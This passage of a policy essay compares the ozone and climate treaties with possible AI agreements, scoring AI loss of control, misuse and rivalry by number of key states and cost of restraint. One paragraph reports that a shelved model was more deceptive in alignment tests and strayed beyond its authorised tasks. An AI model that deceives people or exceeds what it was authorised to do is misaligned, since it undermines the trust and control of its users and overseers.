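Cheating also becomes more tempting. In the previous section's pollution game, mutual cuts were worth 1 to each country and cheating was worth 2. With r at 0.5, mutual cuts are worth only 0.5 and cheating is worth 2.5, because it leaves the other country with −1. If cheating would end cooperation permanently, a country now has reason to keep its promise only if it values next year's payoff at least 80 per cent as much as this year's, up from 50 per cent.

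Concern for relative gains does much less harm if the original problem was not a prisoner's dilemma. In the game about radio standards, when r is 0.5, a common standard X is still worth 2 to one country and 0.5 to the other, and both would get 0 without it. More competitors can also weaken the effect of this concern. Suppose 11 states each compare themselves with the average of the other ten. If two of them make a deal that brings each partner g and the other states nothing, each partner values the deal at g − rg/10. With r at 0.5, each loses only 5 per cent of the deal's value, because both pull ahead of the nine other states.

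Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, disputes the claim that relative gains concerns inhibit cooperation less as the number of states rises. He argues that states care about percentage gains, and that the number of states usually grows because an existing one breaks up. Under these assumptions, relative gains concerns can continue to inhibit cooperation.

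In 2006, Frank Grundig applied the argument to actual cases by comparing cooperation on ozone, climate and trade. Two trading partners can keep most of the benefits to themselves, as in the deal among 11 states, but countries that protect the atmosphere cannot. If a third country joins the pollution game and does not cut, it gets 4 from the other two countries' cuts while they get 1 each. States that worry about relative gains then have an extra reason not to act first, and adding more bystanders does not weaken that reason.

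### How the ozone regime made it costly to stay out

The ozone regime reached every country, which is hard to reconcile with a limit of three. Neumayer reports one explanation that fits the theory. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found that the Montreal Protocol reduced CFCs by little more than the major producers would have done out of self-interest. But their evidence mostly concerns reductions made before the treaty took effect, so it does less to explain why poorer countries, whose CFC use was set to grow, later joined.

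Besides the fund for poorer countries, the main reason countries joined was trade. Parties to the protocol had to ban trade with non-parties in the controlled chemicals and in many products that contained them. A country that stayed out could not buy CFCs from members or sell them refrigerators that contained CFCs. The ban also stopped factories from moving abroad to escape the rules. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out that they would have lost access to the members' markets.

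This changes the incentives in a way that Barrett's simple model leaves out. Suppose a state loses 3 more than it gains by joining, and each existing member's trade ban makes an outsider lose 0.5. With four members, an outsider loses 2 in trade and prefers to stay out, but with ten it loses 5 and joins. The tipping point is six members, and each new member after that further increases the loss from staying out. *Earth stewardship* describes the result as a shift from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination problem, in which countries want to join if most others do.

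A coordination problem can still end badly, because nobody has a reason to join if nobody else has joined. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, warn that linking trade to a public good is unreliable, because in their laboratory experiments it helped or hurt depending on how the gains from trade compared with the gains from the public good. The ozone negotiators reduced the risk by letting the protocol take effect only after ratification by at least 11 states that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, so membership was large from the start.

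Kyoto had no comparable penalty for staying out, which Barrett considered a crucial difference at the time. He makes a similar complaint about the Paris Agreement in Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, arguing that it gives countries no assurance that others will contribute. The economist William Nordhaus has proposed a climate club whose members give each other trade benefits denied to outsiders. It would be harder to run than the ozone version, because only a limited range of products contained CFCs, whereas producing almost any traded good releases some carbon dioxide.

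### Victor's case for small groups

Victor blames the early failure of the climate regime on how governments bargained. They tried to involve every nation in legally binding agreements and treated the UN convention as the only forum. Because countries had very different preferences, the talks could end in three ways, and all three happened within two decades. In 1992 governments weakened the text until everyone could accept it. In Kyoto they set limits for only 35 countries, which promised to cut emissions by an average of 5 per cent from 1990 levels, although most of the growth in emissions was happening in other countries. In Copenhagen in 2009 they reached gridlock.

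Victor thinks small groups should work on parts of the problem and let cooperation deepen from there. By 2016 such groups were already making progress on forests and on short-lived pollutants such as soot and methane. His model is the trade regime, which began in the 1940s with simple agreements that suited each country's interests. Governments tackled the easier problems first and took on harder ones in later rounds.

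Bargaining is easier in small groups, but states are still tempted to stay out. In Barrett's model, three states out of ten can reach an agreement but close only 7 per cent of the gap. Victor's argument is therefore strongest when a few states cause most of the harm. Kyoto also covered a smaller group, but it left out the countries where emissions were growing fastest.

### Key states for ozone and climate

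A reasonable way to count key states is to find the smallest group that accounts for about three-quarters of the harmful activity, treating the European Union as one state. An analyst must then ask who else could take up the activity if that group stopped.

*Governing the invisible commons* (Epstein, Pérez and colleagues, 2014) describes how a few rich countries, mainly the United States and members of the European Community, made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals. That makes two or three key actors, or about five if we include China and India, which could have become large producers later.

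Epstein and colleagues rated the states as a large and divided group that looked unlikely to succeed. They counted everyone affected, including the many poorer countries with little production. But these countries negotiated as a bloc, with the UN Environment Programme as their unofficial representative. The executive committee of the ozone fund still has seven members from developed countries and seven from developing ones. Organising states into blocs can make the number of negotiating actors much smaller than the number of parties.

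For climate, the same rule gives roughly 20, because the members of the G20 produce about three-quarters of greenhouse gas emissions. China, the United States, India and the European Union produce more than half. Epstein and colleagues mention the argument that China and the United States could together achieve a great deal even if many others did nothing. But the two could not stop warming alone, because that requires cutting net carbon dioxide emissions to about zero, and the remaining emissions come from well over 100 states.

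### From two states to anyone with a server

If the harmful activity is training the most capable models, the two key states are the United States and China. Counting firms or chip suppliers instead would give different numbers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models the AI race as one between two major states or blocs.

The number of key actors rises when developers publish their models' weights (trained parameters). In late October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter model Large 4, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. A month later, Kimi ranked first among open-weight models on an index by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, as Sebastian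 Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which it presents as an American alternative to Chinese models.

These models are somewhat behind the frontier. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026) reports that Ergo passed 65 per cent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 per cent at ten times the cost. An agreement covering every state with a strong open-weight developer would now have to include at least the United States, China and France.

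An agreement that had to cover everyone who can run a large open-weight model would need far more parties than any treaty has. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up about 500 gigabytes. It is too large for an ordinary laptop but fits on a single server with several specialised chips, which a company, a university or a criminal group can rent. The developer cannot revoke these users' access. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) concludes that open weights have already made significant potential for harm impossible to contain, and that controlling hardware will become less useful as algorithms become more efficient.

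Developers can still make a model less dangerous before they publish it. The Next Web reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi's training data, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous version had scored 33 per cent, so the release still gave everyone who downloaded it a much better hacking tool.

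Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, adds developers as well as users because it lets a company catch up without repeating all of the original research. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's report on the advisory. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026).

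How much distillation explains the followers' progress affects who the key actors are. If the US official is right, the followers depend on the leaders and would have less to copy if the leaders slowed down, so an agreement among a few American companies would also slow their competitors, at least for a while. If distillation explains only a small part of their progress, the followers could keep going and overtake the leaders. Either way, the six companies are all in one country, so distillation has so far added more firms than states to the count.

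Several proposals for AI would use trade restrictions as the ozone regime did. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes one in which an international body certifies states that meet safety standards, and certified states restrict trade in AI products with the rest. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* suggests that democracies form a coalition and admit only AI services that meet verifiable standards. If the United States and China both joined such a group, few countries could afford to stay out. But trade restrictions work on companies that want to sell something, and would do little to stop users from copying free downloads across borders.

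### Scores for the three AI problems

A small number of key states earns a favourable score if outsiders cannot easily undo what those states achieve.

| Problem | Key actors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 2 or 3 producers, about 5 with likely newcomers | Favourable |
| Climate | About 20 states | Unfavourable |
| AI: loss of control | 2 states | Favourable for now |
| AI: misuse | At least 3 states before a release, anyone with suitable hardware afterwards | Unfavourable |
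| AI: rivalry | 2 states | Mixed |

Loss of control gets a favourable score because the most capable systems belong to companies in two countries. The score is temporary if the danger starts at a fixed level of capability. Open-weight models trail the frontier by some months, so a system that only a few companies can build today may soon be available to many more. The two governments would have the best chance of containing the problem before then, and they would have to stop the release of weights as well as control training.

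In the number of key actors, AI misuse is closer to the wildlife trade than to ozone depletion. Mitchell quotes Jacobson and Brown Weiss, who attribute part of the difficulty of enforcing the endangered species convention to the millions of people who could trade illegally, whereas only a limited number of factories made ozone-depleting chemicals. AI misuse resembles the ozone case while the weights are private, because a few developers decide what to release, but one developer's release is enough to make it resemble the wildlife case. Several strong models are already public, so the score is unfavourable, although governments could still limit how much worse the problem gets.

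Rivalry has the fewest possible key actors, two. In Barrett's model, two states would close the entire gap, but the model assumes they keep their promises and do not mind if the other gains more. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers the risk that one side will sign an agreement and then break it to win the race. An agreement would be most stable if defecting first added as little as possible to a side's chance of winning. It would also be more stable if it greatly reduced the risk of catastrophe, because a defector would then have more to lose. The score is mixed because two governments can negotiate more easily than 20, but each has only one competitor to compare itself with.

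## The cost of restraint and the availability of substitutes

A small group of governments can still fail to agree if restraint would cost them too much, and a government that gains from restraint may not need an agreement. Both outcomes depend on how the cost of restraint compares with its benefits.

A country will make a cut on its own if its own benefit exceeds its cost. It needs an agreement if the cost lies between its own benefit and the total benefit to all countries. If the cost exceeds that total, the cut is not worth making.

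Suppose five identical countries share a problem, and a cut by any one of them brings $10 billion in benefits to each of the five, or $50 billion in all. The table shows the net gain or loss, in billions of dollars, for each country that makes the cut, at three possible costs.

| Cost of each cut | One country cuts alone | All five cut |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | +4 | +44 |
| 30 | −20 | +20 |
| 70 | −60 | −20 |

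If acting costs each of five countries $30 billion, a country loses by acting alone but gains if all five act, so a treaty can help. If someone then invents a substitute that lowers the cost to $6 billion, each country has reason to act even if the others don't. A cheap substitute can therefore achieve some of what a treaty would.

### US estimates for Montreal and Kyoto

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that this comparison explains why the United States pressed for the Montreal Protocol and rejected the Kyoto Protocol. He took his ozone figures, which originate with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), from a book by Barrett, and compiled the Kyoto figures from a study by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. Both sets cover only the United States.

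| | Montreal (billions of 1985 dollars) | Kyoto (billions of 1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 21 | 325 |
| Benefit if all parties comply | 3,575 | 12 |
| Benefit if the US acts alone | 1,373 | 0 |

On these numbers, the United States would have got back about $65 for every dollar it spent if it had acted alone to protect the ozone layer. Under Kyoto, it would have lost money even if every party had complied.

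The ozone benefits are so large mainly because of skin cancer. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) assumed that without controls the use of CFCs and halons (related chemicals used in fire extinguishers) would grow until 2050, and that at least half of the ozone layer would be gone by 2100. It projected about 3.7 million additional skin cancer deaths among Americans born before 2075, and multiplied the deaths that controls would prevent by an estimated value of a human life. Avoided skin cancers make up about 98 per cent of the benefits it priced, and the rest comes from cataracts, crops, fisheries and everything else. The analysis counted costs only up to 2075, although many of the people in its cancer projections would live well beyond that year.

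Sunstein also reports worldwide benefits of about $1.1 trillion and costs of $235 billion, figures that build on a Canadian study from 1997. These benefits are almost five times the costs, but less than a third of what EPA expected for the United States alone. Much of the difference is probably due to the period covered, because the Canadian figures stop at 2060 and include only 333,500 avoided deaths from skin cancer. Even if EPA had overstated the American benefits sixtyfold, the benefits to the United States of acting alone would still have exceeded the costs.

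The Kyoto estimates are less reliable. Nordhaus and Boyer's estimates of the American cost range from $91 billion, if companies could buy emission permits anywhere in the world, to $852 billion, if they could not trade permits with other countries. The $325 billion in the table assumes trade among industrialised countries only. The zero reflects Sunstein's own rough assumption that the United States could not noticeably reduce its climate damage by acting alone.

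The small benefit of $12 billion also reflects how little Kyoto would have done. Nordhaus and Boyer expected it to reduce warming by 0.03°C by 2100, and put the total damage from climate change at around $4 trillion worldwide. One weak treaty was a bad deal for the United States, but cutting emissions could still have been worthwhile for the world. Sunstein's figures still put Kyoto itself in the bottom row of the five-country table for the world, with benefits of $96 billion and costs of at least $217 billion. Barrett (1998) concluded instead in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol* that the total benefits should exceed the costs if countries made the cuts as cheaply as possible, though he doubted that they would.

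Daniel Magraw, in a comment on a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, objected that the comparison understates how different the two problems are, and that cost-benefit analysis is an unreliable method. Sunstein claims only that American politicians saw the two treaties in roughly this way, not that the figures are right. There is good evidence for this. In 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 for strong action on ozone, and ten years later it voted 95 to 0 against the kind of climate treaty that Kyoto became. Inside the Reagan administration, EPA wanted strict controls on CFCs and the budget office opposed them. A study by the president's economic advisers helped to settle the argument by finding that the benefits of preventing deaths from skin cancer far outweighed the costs. But EPA's final analysis dates from August 1988, eleven months after governments signed the protocol, so its exact numbers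 cannot have been the basis for the decision to sign.

The United States stood to gain a great deal by acting alone, but it still wanted a treaty because unilateral action would mostly have delayed ozone depletion. EPA projected that depletion in 2050 would be 15.7 per cent without controls, 10.4 per cent if only the United States acted and 1.9 per cent under the protocol. By 2100, as other countries' use grew, the figures would be 50 per cent, 49 per cent and 1.2 per cent. Other governments also had not concluded that cuts were in their own interest. The European Community was offering only a freeze in 1987, and developing countries did not think cuts were worth the cost to them.

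### Which side each country takes

In 1994 two political scientists, Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta, used much the same comparison to predict how countries would behave in negotiations. They replaced benefits with ecological vulnerability, meaning how badly a country suffers from the problem. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002), in *National Self-interest*, restate the scheme as follows, with "draggers" as their word for laggards:

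| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low abatement cost** | Bystander | Pusher |
| **High abatement cost** | Laggard | Intermediate |

Pushers demand the strictest rules and laggards demand the weakest. Bystanders could act cheaply but have little reason to, while intermediates have reason to act but would find it expensive.

The predictions were largely right for ozone. For acid rain in Europe, the scheme explained only the pushers well, and most other countries did little, whichever group they belonged to. Ian Rowlands later applied the scheme to climate policy and found that 11 of 24 countries behaved as predicted, a modest improvement on the eight or so that random guesses among three possible responses would have got right. Yasuko Kawashima's interviews in five industrialised countries suggest that the scheme fell short partly because political leaders in the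 Netherlands, Germany and Japan had pushed for emission cuts regardless of the costs or the scientific evidence.

Even the ozone case had exceptions. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's scheme classed the United States as an intermediate and West Germany as a laggard, yet both supported large cuts by the end of the negotiations. One reason may be that the scheme ranks countries against each other. A country can have higher costs than most and still gain far more than it spends, as EPA thought the United States would. The two axes help sort countries into likely allies and opponents, but they cannot show whether any country would act alone.

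Countries can also change position on the grid. Germany changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s, when Germans learned how badly it was damaging their own forests. New technology or payments from richer countries can turn an intermediate into a pusher by lowering its abatement cost. Both changed countries' positions in the ozone regime.

### Which came first, the controls or the substitutes

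A common explanation for the ozone regime's success is that substitutes for CFCs were available. The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator, a Swiss foundation, repeats it in *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, which says the substitutes were "close at hand". If so, governments only had to ban something that industry could easily replace, and the case offers few lessons for problems without such substitutes.

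American consumers cut their purchases of aerosol spray cans by more than half in the 1970s. The EPA banned most CFC propellants in 1978, and US production of CFC aerosols fell by nearly 95 per cent. The change cost little, and few people minded switching to substitutes such as a different deodorant.

CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and solvents. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, writes that when the regime began, no substitute was readily apparent and any that emerged seemed likely to be expensive. She credits American regulation with starting the search for substitutes, because it signalled to companies that they would lose some of their CFC markets. By 1986 the companies had made enough progress that American industry softened its opposition, and DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits.

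In 1988 the EPA calculated what would happen if the chemicals meant to replace CFCs arrived late. If industry was slow to save CFCs in other ways, a two-year delay would have made it difficult to meet the protocol's target of a 20 per cent cut in 1993. If industry moved quickly, a delay would have made little difference, because companies could recycle CFCs, recover them from old equipment or stop wasting them, usually for less than the price of a new chemical. A substitute could therefore be a method as well as a chemical, such as a better way of cleaning circuit boards or servicing a car's air conditioner, and regulators could not know in advance how many of these methods would emerge.

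The Montreal Protocol gave companies a reason to find substitutes. Governments set up four expert panels in October 1988, including panels on technology and economics, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Many members on the technical side worked in the industries concerned or set standards for them. Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, describes how the process reinforced itself. Once the panels identified an alternative to a chemical, governments could phase the chemical out. Companies that expected this had more reason to develop alternatives, because the ban would create a market for them. Edward Parson's history of the regime, *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, also gives the panels much of the credit for finding ways to do without CFCs.

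Governments could act on the panels' findings quickly. DeSombre points out that the parties can speed up the phase-out of an already controlled chemical with a two-thirds vote. The decision binds even those who voted against it, and no country has to ratify it. By 1992 industrialised countries had replaced the original 50 per cent cut with a promise to stop using the main CFCs altogether by 1996. Switching away from CFCs cost far less than many people had predicted.

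Companies might have developed some of these alternatives anyway, since American rules and research into substitutes both predated the treaty. But the substitutes were not ready when the treaty was signed. The influence ran mostly from controls to cheaper substitutes, although cheaper substitutes also helped make controls possible.

Substitutes for methyl bromide, a poisonous gas that farmers used to sterilise soil, were relatively easy to find, yet the phase-out took years longer than it had to. In a June 2026 blog post, Florian Jehn describes how American farmers lobbied for an exemption wherever a ban would cause "significant market disruption". Research had already suggested that a ban would cause no such disruption, and it caused none when it finally came. Users of a harmful product can overstate what it would cost them to give it up, and a treaty that grants exemptions based on their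 claims will phase the product out more slowly.

### When the substitute causes another problem

Industry at first replaced many CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to the ozone layer but still contain chlorine. HFCs contain no chlorine, but they became one of the fastest-growing causes of warming. Although the Kyoto Protocol covered HFCs, Barrett reported in 2009 that it had done little to limit them. There was some evidence that Kyoto's system for funding projects in developing countries had caused companies to produce more of them.

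The ozone regime eventually took on the warming caused by the CFC substitutes it had helped to spread. In 2007 its parties agreed to phase out HCFCs faster, a decision that Barrett expected to cut greenhouse gases by at least as much as Kyoto had aimed to. In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius proposed adding HFCs to the Montreal Protocol. Officials in the climate regime objected that HFCs were their responsibility, and the parties took seven years to agree on the Kigali Amendment. By January 2026, 172 countries had ratified it. Scientists estimate that reducing HFCs could avoid up to half a degree of warming by the end of the century.

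HFCs were therefore a good substitute for anyone who cared only about ozone. The parties could correct the mistake because the regime already had panels, a fund and a procedure for adding chemicals. Without them, this cheap solution to ozone depletion would probably have kept worsening climate change.

### Paying countries that would not gain

In the five-country example, the countries were identical. Now suppose that a sixth, poorer country would have to spend $5 billion on its own cut and would gain only $2 billion from it. It will refuse unless someone gives it at least $3 billion. If its cut is worth $10 billion to each of the other five, they would still gain far more than they spent by paying it.

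Developing countries were in roughly this position on ozone. The protocol gave those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person ten extra years to comply, and the Multilateral Fund covered their costs of switching. By 2019 the fund had reached $4 billion, according to GESDA.

The ozone fund was cheap relative to the treaty's benefits. It had reached $4 billion after almost three decades. EPA estimated that the United States gained $2.2 trillion more under the treaty than it would have by acting alone, and the fund is less than a fifth of one per cent of that. The comparison is rough, because not all of the gain depended on developing countries and the sums are in dollars of different years. In climate finance, rich countries promised $100 billion for a single year, 25 times the fund's total.

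The fund also checked how its money would be spent. DeSombre reports that at its third meeting the executive committee rejected every work programme that the UN agencies and the World Bank submitted, because the plans were confusing and overlapped. After that, the fund's secretariat sent inadequate proposals back before the committee saw them. The fund could do this partly because it was paying for specific things, such as a factory's new production line, whose costs an engineer could check. It would be much harder to work out what a country loses by developing more slowly.

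### How cheap renewable energy changed the climate score

Barrett compared the ozone and climate regimes in 2009 and called the starting conditions for ozone unusually favourable. Ozone depletion harmed every country, the damage was large and the substitutes cost little. Gradual climate change would benefit some countries but harm many others, and cutting emissions was expensive.

He also thought that Kyoto's targets were a poor way to produce new technology. They covered five years at a time, whereas a coal plant lasts for forty or fifty. An engineer with an idea for replacing coal could not be sure that anyone would still have to cut emissions by the time it was ready. By contrast, the cuts in the Montreal Protocol were permanent.

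Renewable energy became cheap anyway. As with CFCs, much of the early progress came from national policies. Germany, China and other countries subsidised solar panels long before the panels could compete with coal. Renewables are now the cheaper choice for most new energy demand, and China is building the most. For a country that needs a new power station, restraint often passes the unilateral test even if the government does not care about the climate.

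Most of the new capacity, however, meets additional demand and does not replace fossil fuels. An existing coal plant is harder to replace than a new one because its owner has already paid for it and compares only its running costs with the full cost of building something new. Substitutes are also less developed for steel, cement, aviation and much of agriculture. ExxonMobil still expects oil and gas to supply more than half of the world's energy in 2050, though it has a commercial interest in that forecast.

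The score for climate has therefore improved from unfavourable to mixed. Some governments are going well beyond what a narrow comparison of costs and benefits seems to justify. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed on a binding target to cut emissions to 90 per cent below their 1990 level by 2040, although foreign carbon credits can cover up to 5 percentage points of it. Cheaper technology and public concern about the climate must both be part of the reason. Sunstein accepts that moral commitments can lead a government to act this way.

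### Three costs of restraint for AI

For AI, restraint can mean several things. A developer can add safeguards to a model, release it later or not build it at all.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a rare case in which the effect of a safeguard on capability has been measured. By removing cyberattack material from its training data, Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement in hacking scores since the previous version. It probably lost little commercially, since Kimi still became the top-ranked open-weight model. But the loss was small partly because the safeguard left most of the danger in place. Nobody has published an estimate of what Moonshot would have to give up to bring the score back down to the previous version's level, or how much useful security work the model could then no longer do.

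OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited at most two months longer for a new model. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

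OpenAI has not said how much revenue it lost, but its combined revenue with Anthropic gives an upper limit. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) puts the two companies' combined annualised revenue at $100 billion by July 2026, which is about $17 billion over two months. OpenAI's loss must have been far smaller, because it kept selling its existing models and lost only the extra business a better one would have brought.

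Forgoing a capability altogether would cost much more, because the loss would last as long as the limit, and it would also affect people outside the AI companies. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, and Axios attributes the latest upward revision partly to business investment in AI (*U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, November 2026). Goldman Sachs estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its trend, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). A limit on future models would put only part of this growth and employment at risk, because companies also need data centres to run the models they already have. Even so, a fund like the one for ozone could not cover the loss, since its $4 billion equals about two weeks of revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic.

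### Why restraint costs more alone

Sunstein's table gives the same cost whether the United States acts alone or with others. That is a reasonable simplification for a chemical, but not for AI, where much of the cost of restraint comes from falling behind a competitor.

Suppose two developers are each considering whether to delay a model for more safety tests. Delaying costs a developer $1 billion in postponed sales. A developer that delays alone also loses $4 billion worth of customers to its competitor. Each delay makes an accident less likely, which is worth $2 billion to each developer. The first number in each cell is Developer A's net gain and the second is Developer B's.

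| | B delays | B does not delay |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | 3, 3 | −3, 6 |
| **A does not delay** | 6, −3 | 0, 0 |

An agreement doubles the benefit to each company, from $2 billion to $4 billion, and lowers the cost from $5 billion to $1 billion. But each company gains the customers the other loses, so the reward for breaking the agreement is also large. The same reasoning applies to two governments that fear each other's military use of AI. Estimates of what one country would lose by restraining itself alone can therefore greatly overstate what it would lose under a joint agreement.

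The benefits are more uncertain, because experts disagree widely about the size of the risks. The test can still show how large a risk would have to be to justify a given cost. Suppose, hypothetically, that restraint would cost a country $500 billion and losing control of an AI system would cost it $50 trillion. Restraint would then be worth its cost if it lowered the probability of losing control by at least one percentage point. A country that stops alone might not achieve that reduction if another country builds the same system a year later, just as the United States could not have preserved the ozone layer to 2100 by itself.

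### Substitutes for a dangerous capability

People who bought refrigerators wanted cold food and did not care which gas cooled it. Chemists could therefore remove the chlorine that damaged the ozone layer and leave the product much the same. Whether AI has similar substitutes depends on whether customers want the same part of it that makes it dangerous.

The capability that enables misuse is often the same one that makes a model useful. A model that can find flaws in software can help a company repair them or a criminal exploit them. A developer can limit access without destroying the capability by reserving the full version for vetted customers and selling a restricted one to everyone else. That does not work once the weights of the full version are public.

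Loss of control is closer to the CFC case. Customers do not want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so the faults reported in GPT-6.1 Astra were commercial defects as well as safety problems. An equally capable model that reliably stayed under control would be a true substitute, and many customers would prefer it, but no developer can yet guarantee one. Rules that kept unreliable systems off the market might speed up the search, as the phase-outs did for CFCs, because whoever found a solution would have a ready market. But AI researchers do not have as clear a target as the chemists, who knew which element they had to remove.

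Narrower systems are another possible substitute. A model that only forecasts hurricanes or reads mammograms can do its job very well but cannot plan a cyberattack. Such systems could replace general ones wherever the task is known in advance. But much of the appeal of a general model is that it can take on tasks nobody specified when it was built, and OpenAI and Anthropic have earned their revenue mainly by selling general models. Narrow systems would probably cover some uses at low cost and leave the most profitable ones without a substitute.

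Substitutes have the worst prospects where the motive is rivalry. A government that wants an advantage over another will not accept a safer system that gives it a smaller advantage. But it may accept an equal limit on both sides, because that leaves its relative position unchanged.

Progress on one of the three AI problems could make the other two worse, much as HFCs replaced chemicals that damaged the ozone layer but contributed to global warming. A model that reliably obeys its owner reduces the danger of losing control, but it is also a better tool for an owner who wants to build a weapon or defeat a rival state.

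### Scoring the cost of restraint

A problem scores favourably here if the key actors would gain from restraint even if they acted alone, or if substitutes mean they would lose little by it. It gets a mixed score if this is true of some important steps but not others.

| Problem | Cost of restraint | Substitutes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Far below the benefit to the US alone | Few at first, cheap after controls began | Favourable |
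| Climate | Low for new power stations, high elsewhere | Cheap for electricity, limited for other uses | Mixed |
| AI: loss of control | Modest for safeguards and short delays, high for forgoing a capability | Controllable models would qualify, but nobody can guarantee them | Mixed |
| AI: misuse | Low for partial safeguards, high for thorough ones | Few, because attackers and customers want the same abilities | Unfavourable |
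| AI: rivalry | Very high alone, much lower if both sides accept equal limits | None | Unfavourable |

Loss of control has the best score of the three because a failure would hurt a developer's own customers and country, and because companies already accept some restraint at their own expense without a treaty. The score would become favourable if researchers found a reliable way to control capable models, and unfavourable if the only safe course were to stop building them.

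The score for misuse is harder to decide. Moonshot's filter shows that a company can do something about misuse at little cost, but a government that wanted to return the risk to its earlier level would have to remove abilities that people pay for. It would also bear the whole cost of restricting its own companies, while many of the people it protected would live abroad.

Rivalry is unfavourable because neither government would restrain itself alone and neither has a substitute for frontier AI. An equal limit on both sides would remove most of the military disadvantage of restraint, but each government would still give up the civilian benefits and have to trust the other to keep to the limit.

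## Industry concentration and the interests of firms

Firms have to carry out much of the restraint that governments agree to. How they respond depends partly on industry concentration, the degree to which a few firms account for most of an industry's output. A common measure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. Four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a hundred equal firms score 100. US competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

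Concentration can help a regime because inspectors have fewer sites to monitor, and because a large firm may expect to profit from the rules. It can also hurt a regime, because a few big firms can organise against a rule more easily than thousands of small ones, and because governments tend to protect a large domestic firm as a national champion.

According to State Department papers released with Benedick's *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1987), the United States, Japan and the European Community accounted for about 90 per cent of world CFC production and consumption. Within those economies, fewer than half a dozen companies dominated the industry. Epstein and colleagues point out that, in theory, such a small group with similar interests should have been able to block a treaty.

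### Who gains and who pays

Oye and Maxwell (1994) argue in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management* that regulation works best when it brings tangible benefits to the firms it regulates. They call such situations "Stiglerian", after the economist George Stigler, who thought industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. In these situations, the regulated firms lobby for the rules, everyone else bears a small share of the costs, and the rules tend to last.

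In an "Olsonian" situation, named after the economist Mancur Olson, many people share the benefits of a rule and a few firms bear the costs. Suppose a rule would cost one company $100 million and be worth $5 to each of 100 million people. The public would gain five times what the company lost. But the company has reason to spend millions fighting the rule, and hardly anyone will spend an afternoon defending it. Even if the rule passes, the company will keep trying to weaken it.

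Oye and Maxwell propose compensating the losers so that they have a reason to accept the rule. Germany did this in 2020, when it agreed to pay its lignite plant operators €4.35 billion as part of its exit from coal.

### DuPont, 1974 to 1988

By the mid-1970s the American chemical company DuPont had more than half of US capacity for making CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces how DuPont moved from opposing controls to demanding them.

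When chemists first linked CFCs to ozone loss in 1974, DuPont and other companies put $3–5 million into academic research and asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. DuPont warned that CFC-related industries contributed more than $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed over 200,000 people. It also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

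DuPont lost the argument over spray cans anyway. In 1975 the consumer goods company Johnson Wax announced it would stop using CFC propellants, and other companies followed, putting up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. American producers were left with too many factories, and the real price of CFCs stayed flat for more than a decade. European governments had rejected a ban, so Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain and Atochem in France went on selling CFCs for aerosols. Maxwell and Briscoe report that US producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market because of the American ban.

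In 1980 the EPA proposed to extend the CFC controls to other uses. DuPont helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users, to oppose the proposal. The threat of regulation soon faded because the Reagan administration disliked the idea and new scientific reports lowered the estimates of ozone loss. According to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005), DuPont then dropped its research on substitutes, on which it had spent about $70 million in the late 1970s.

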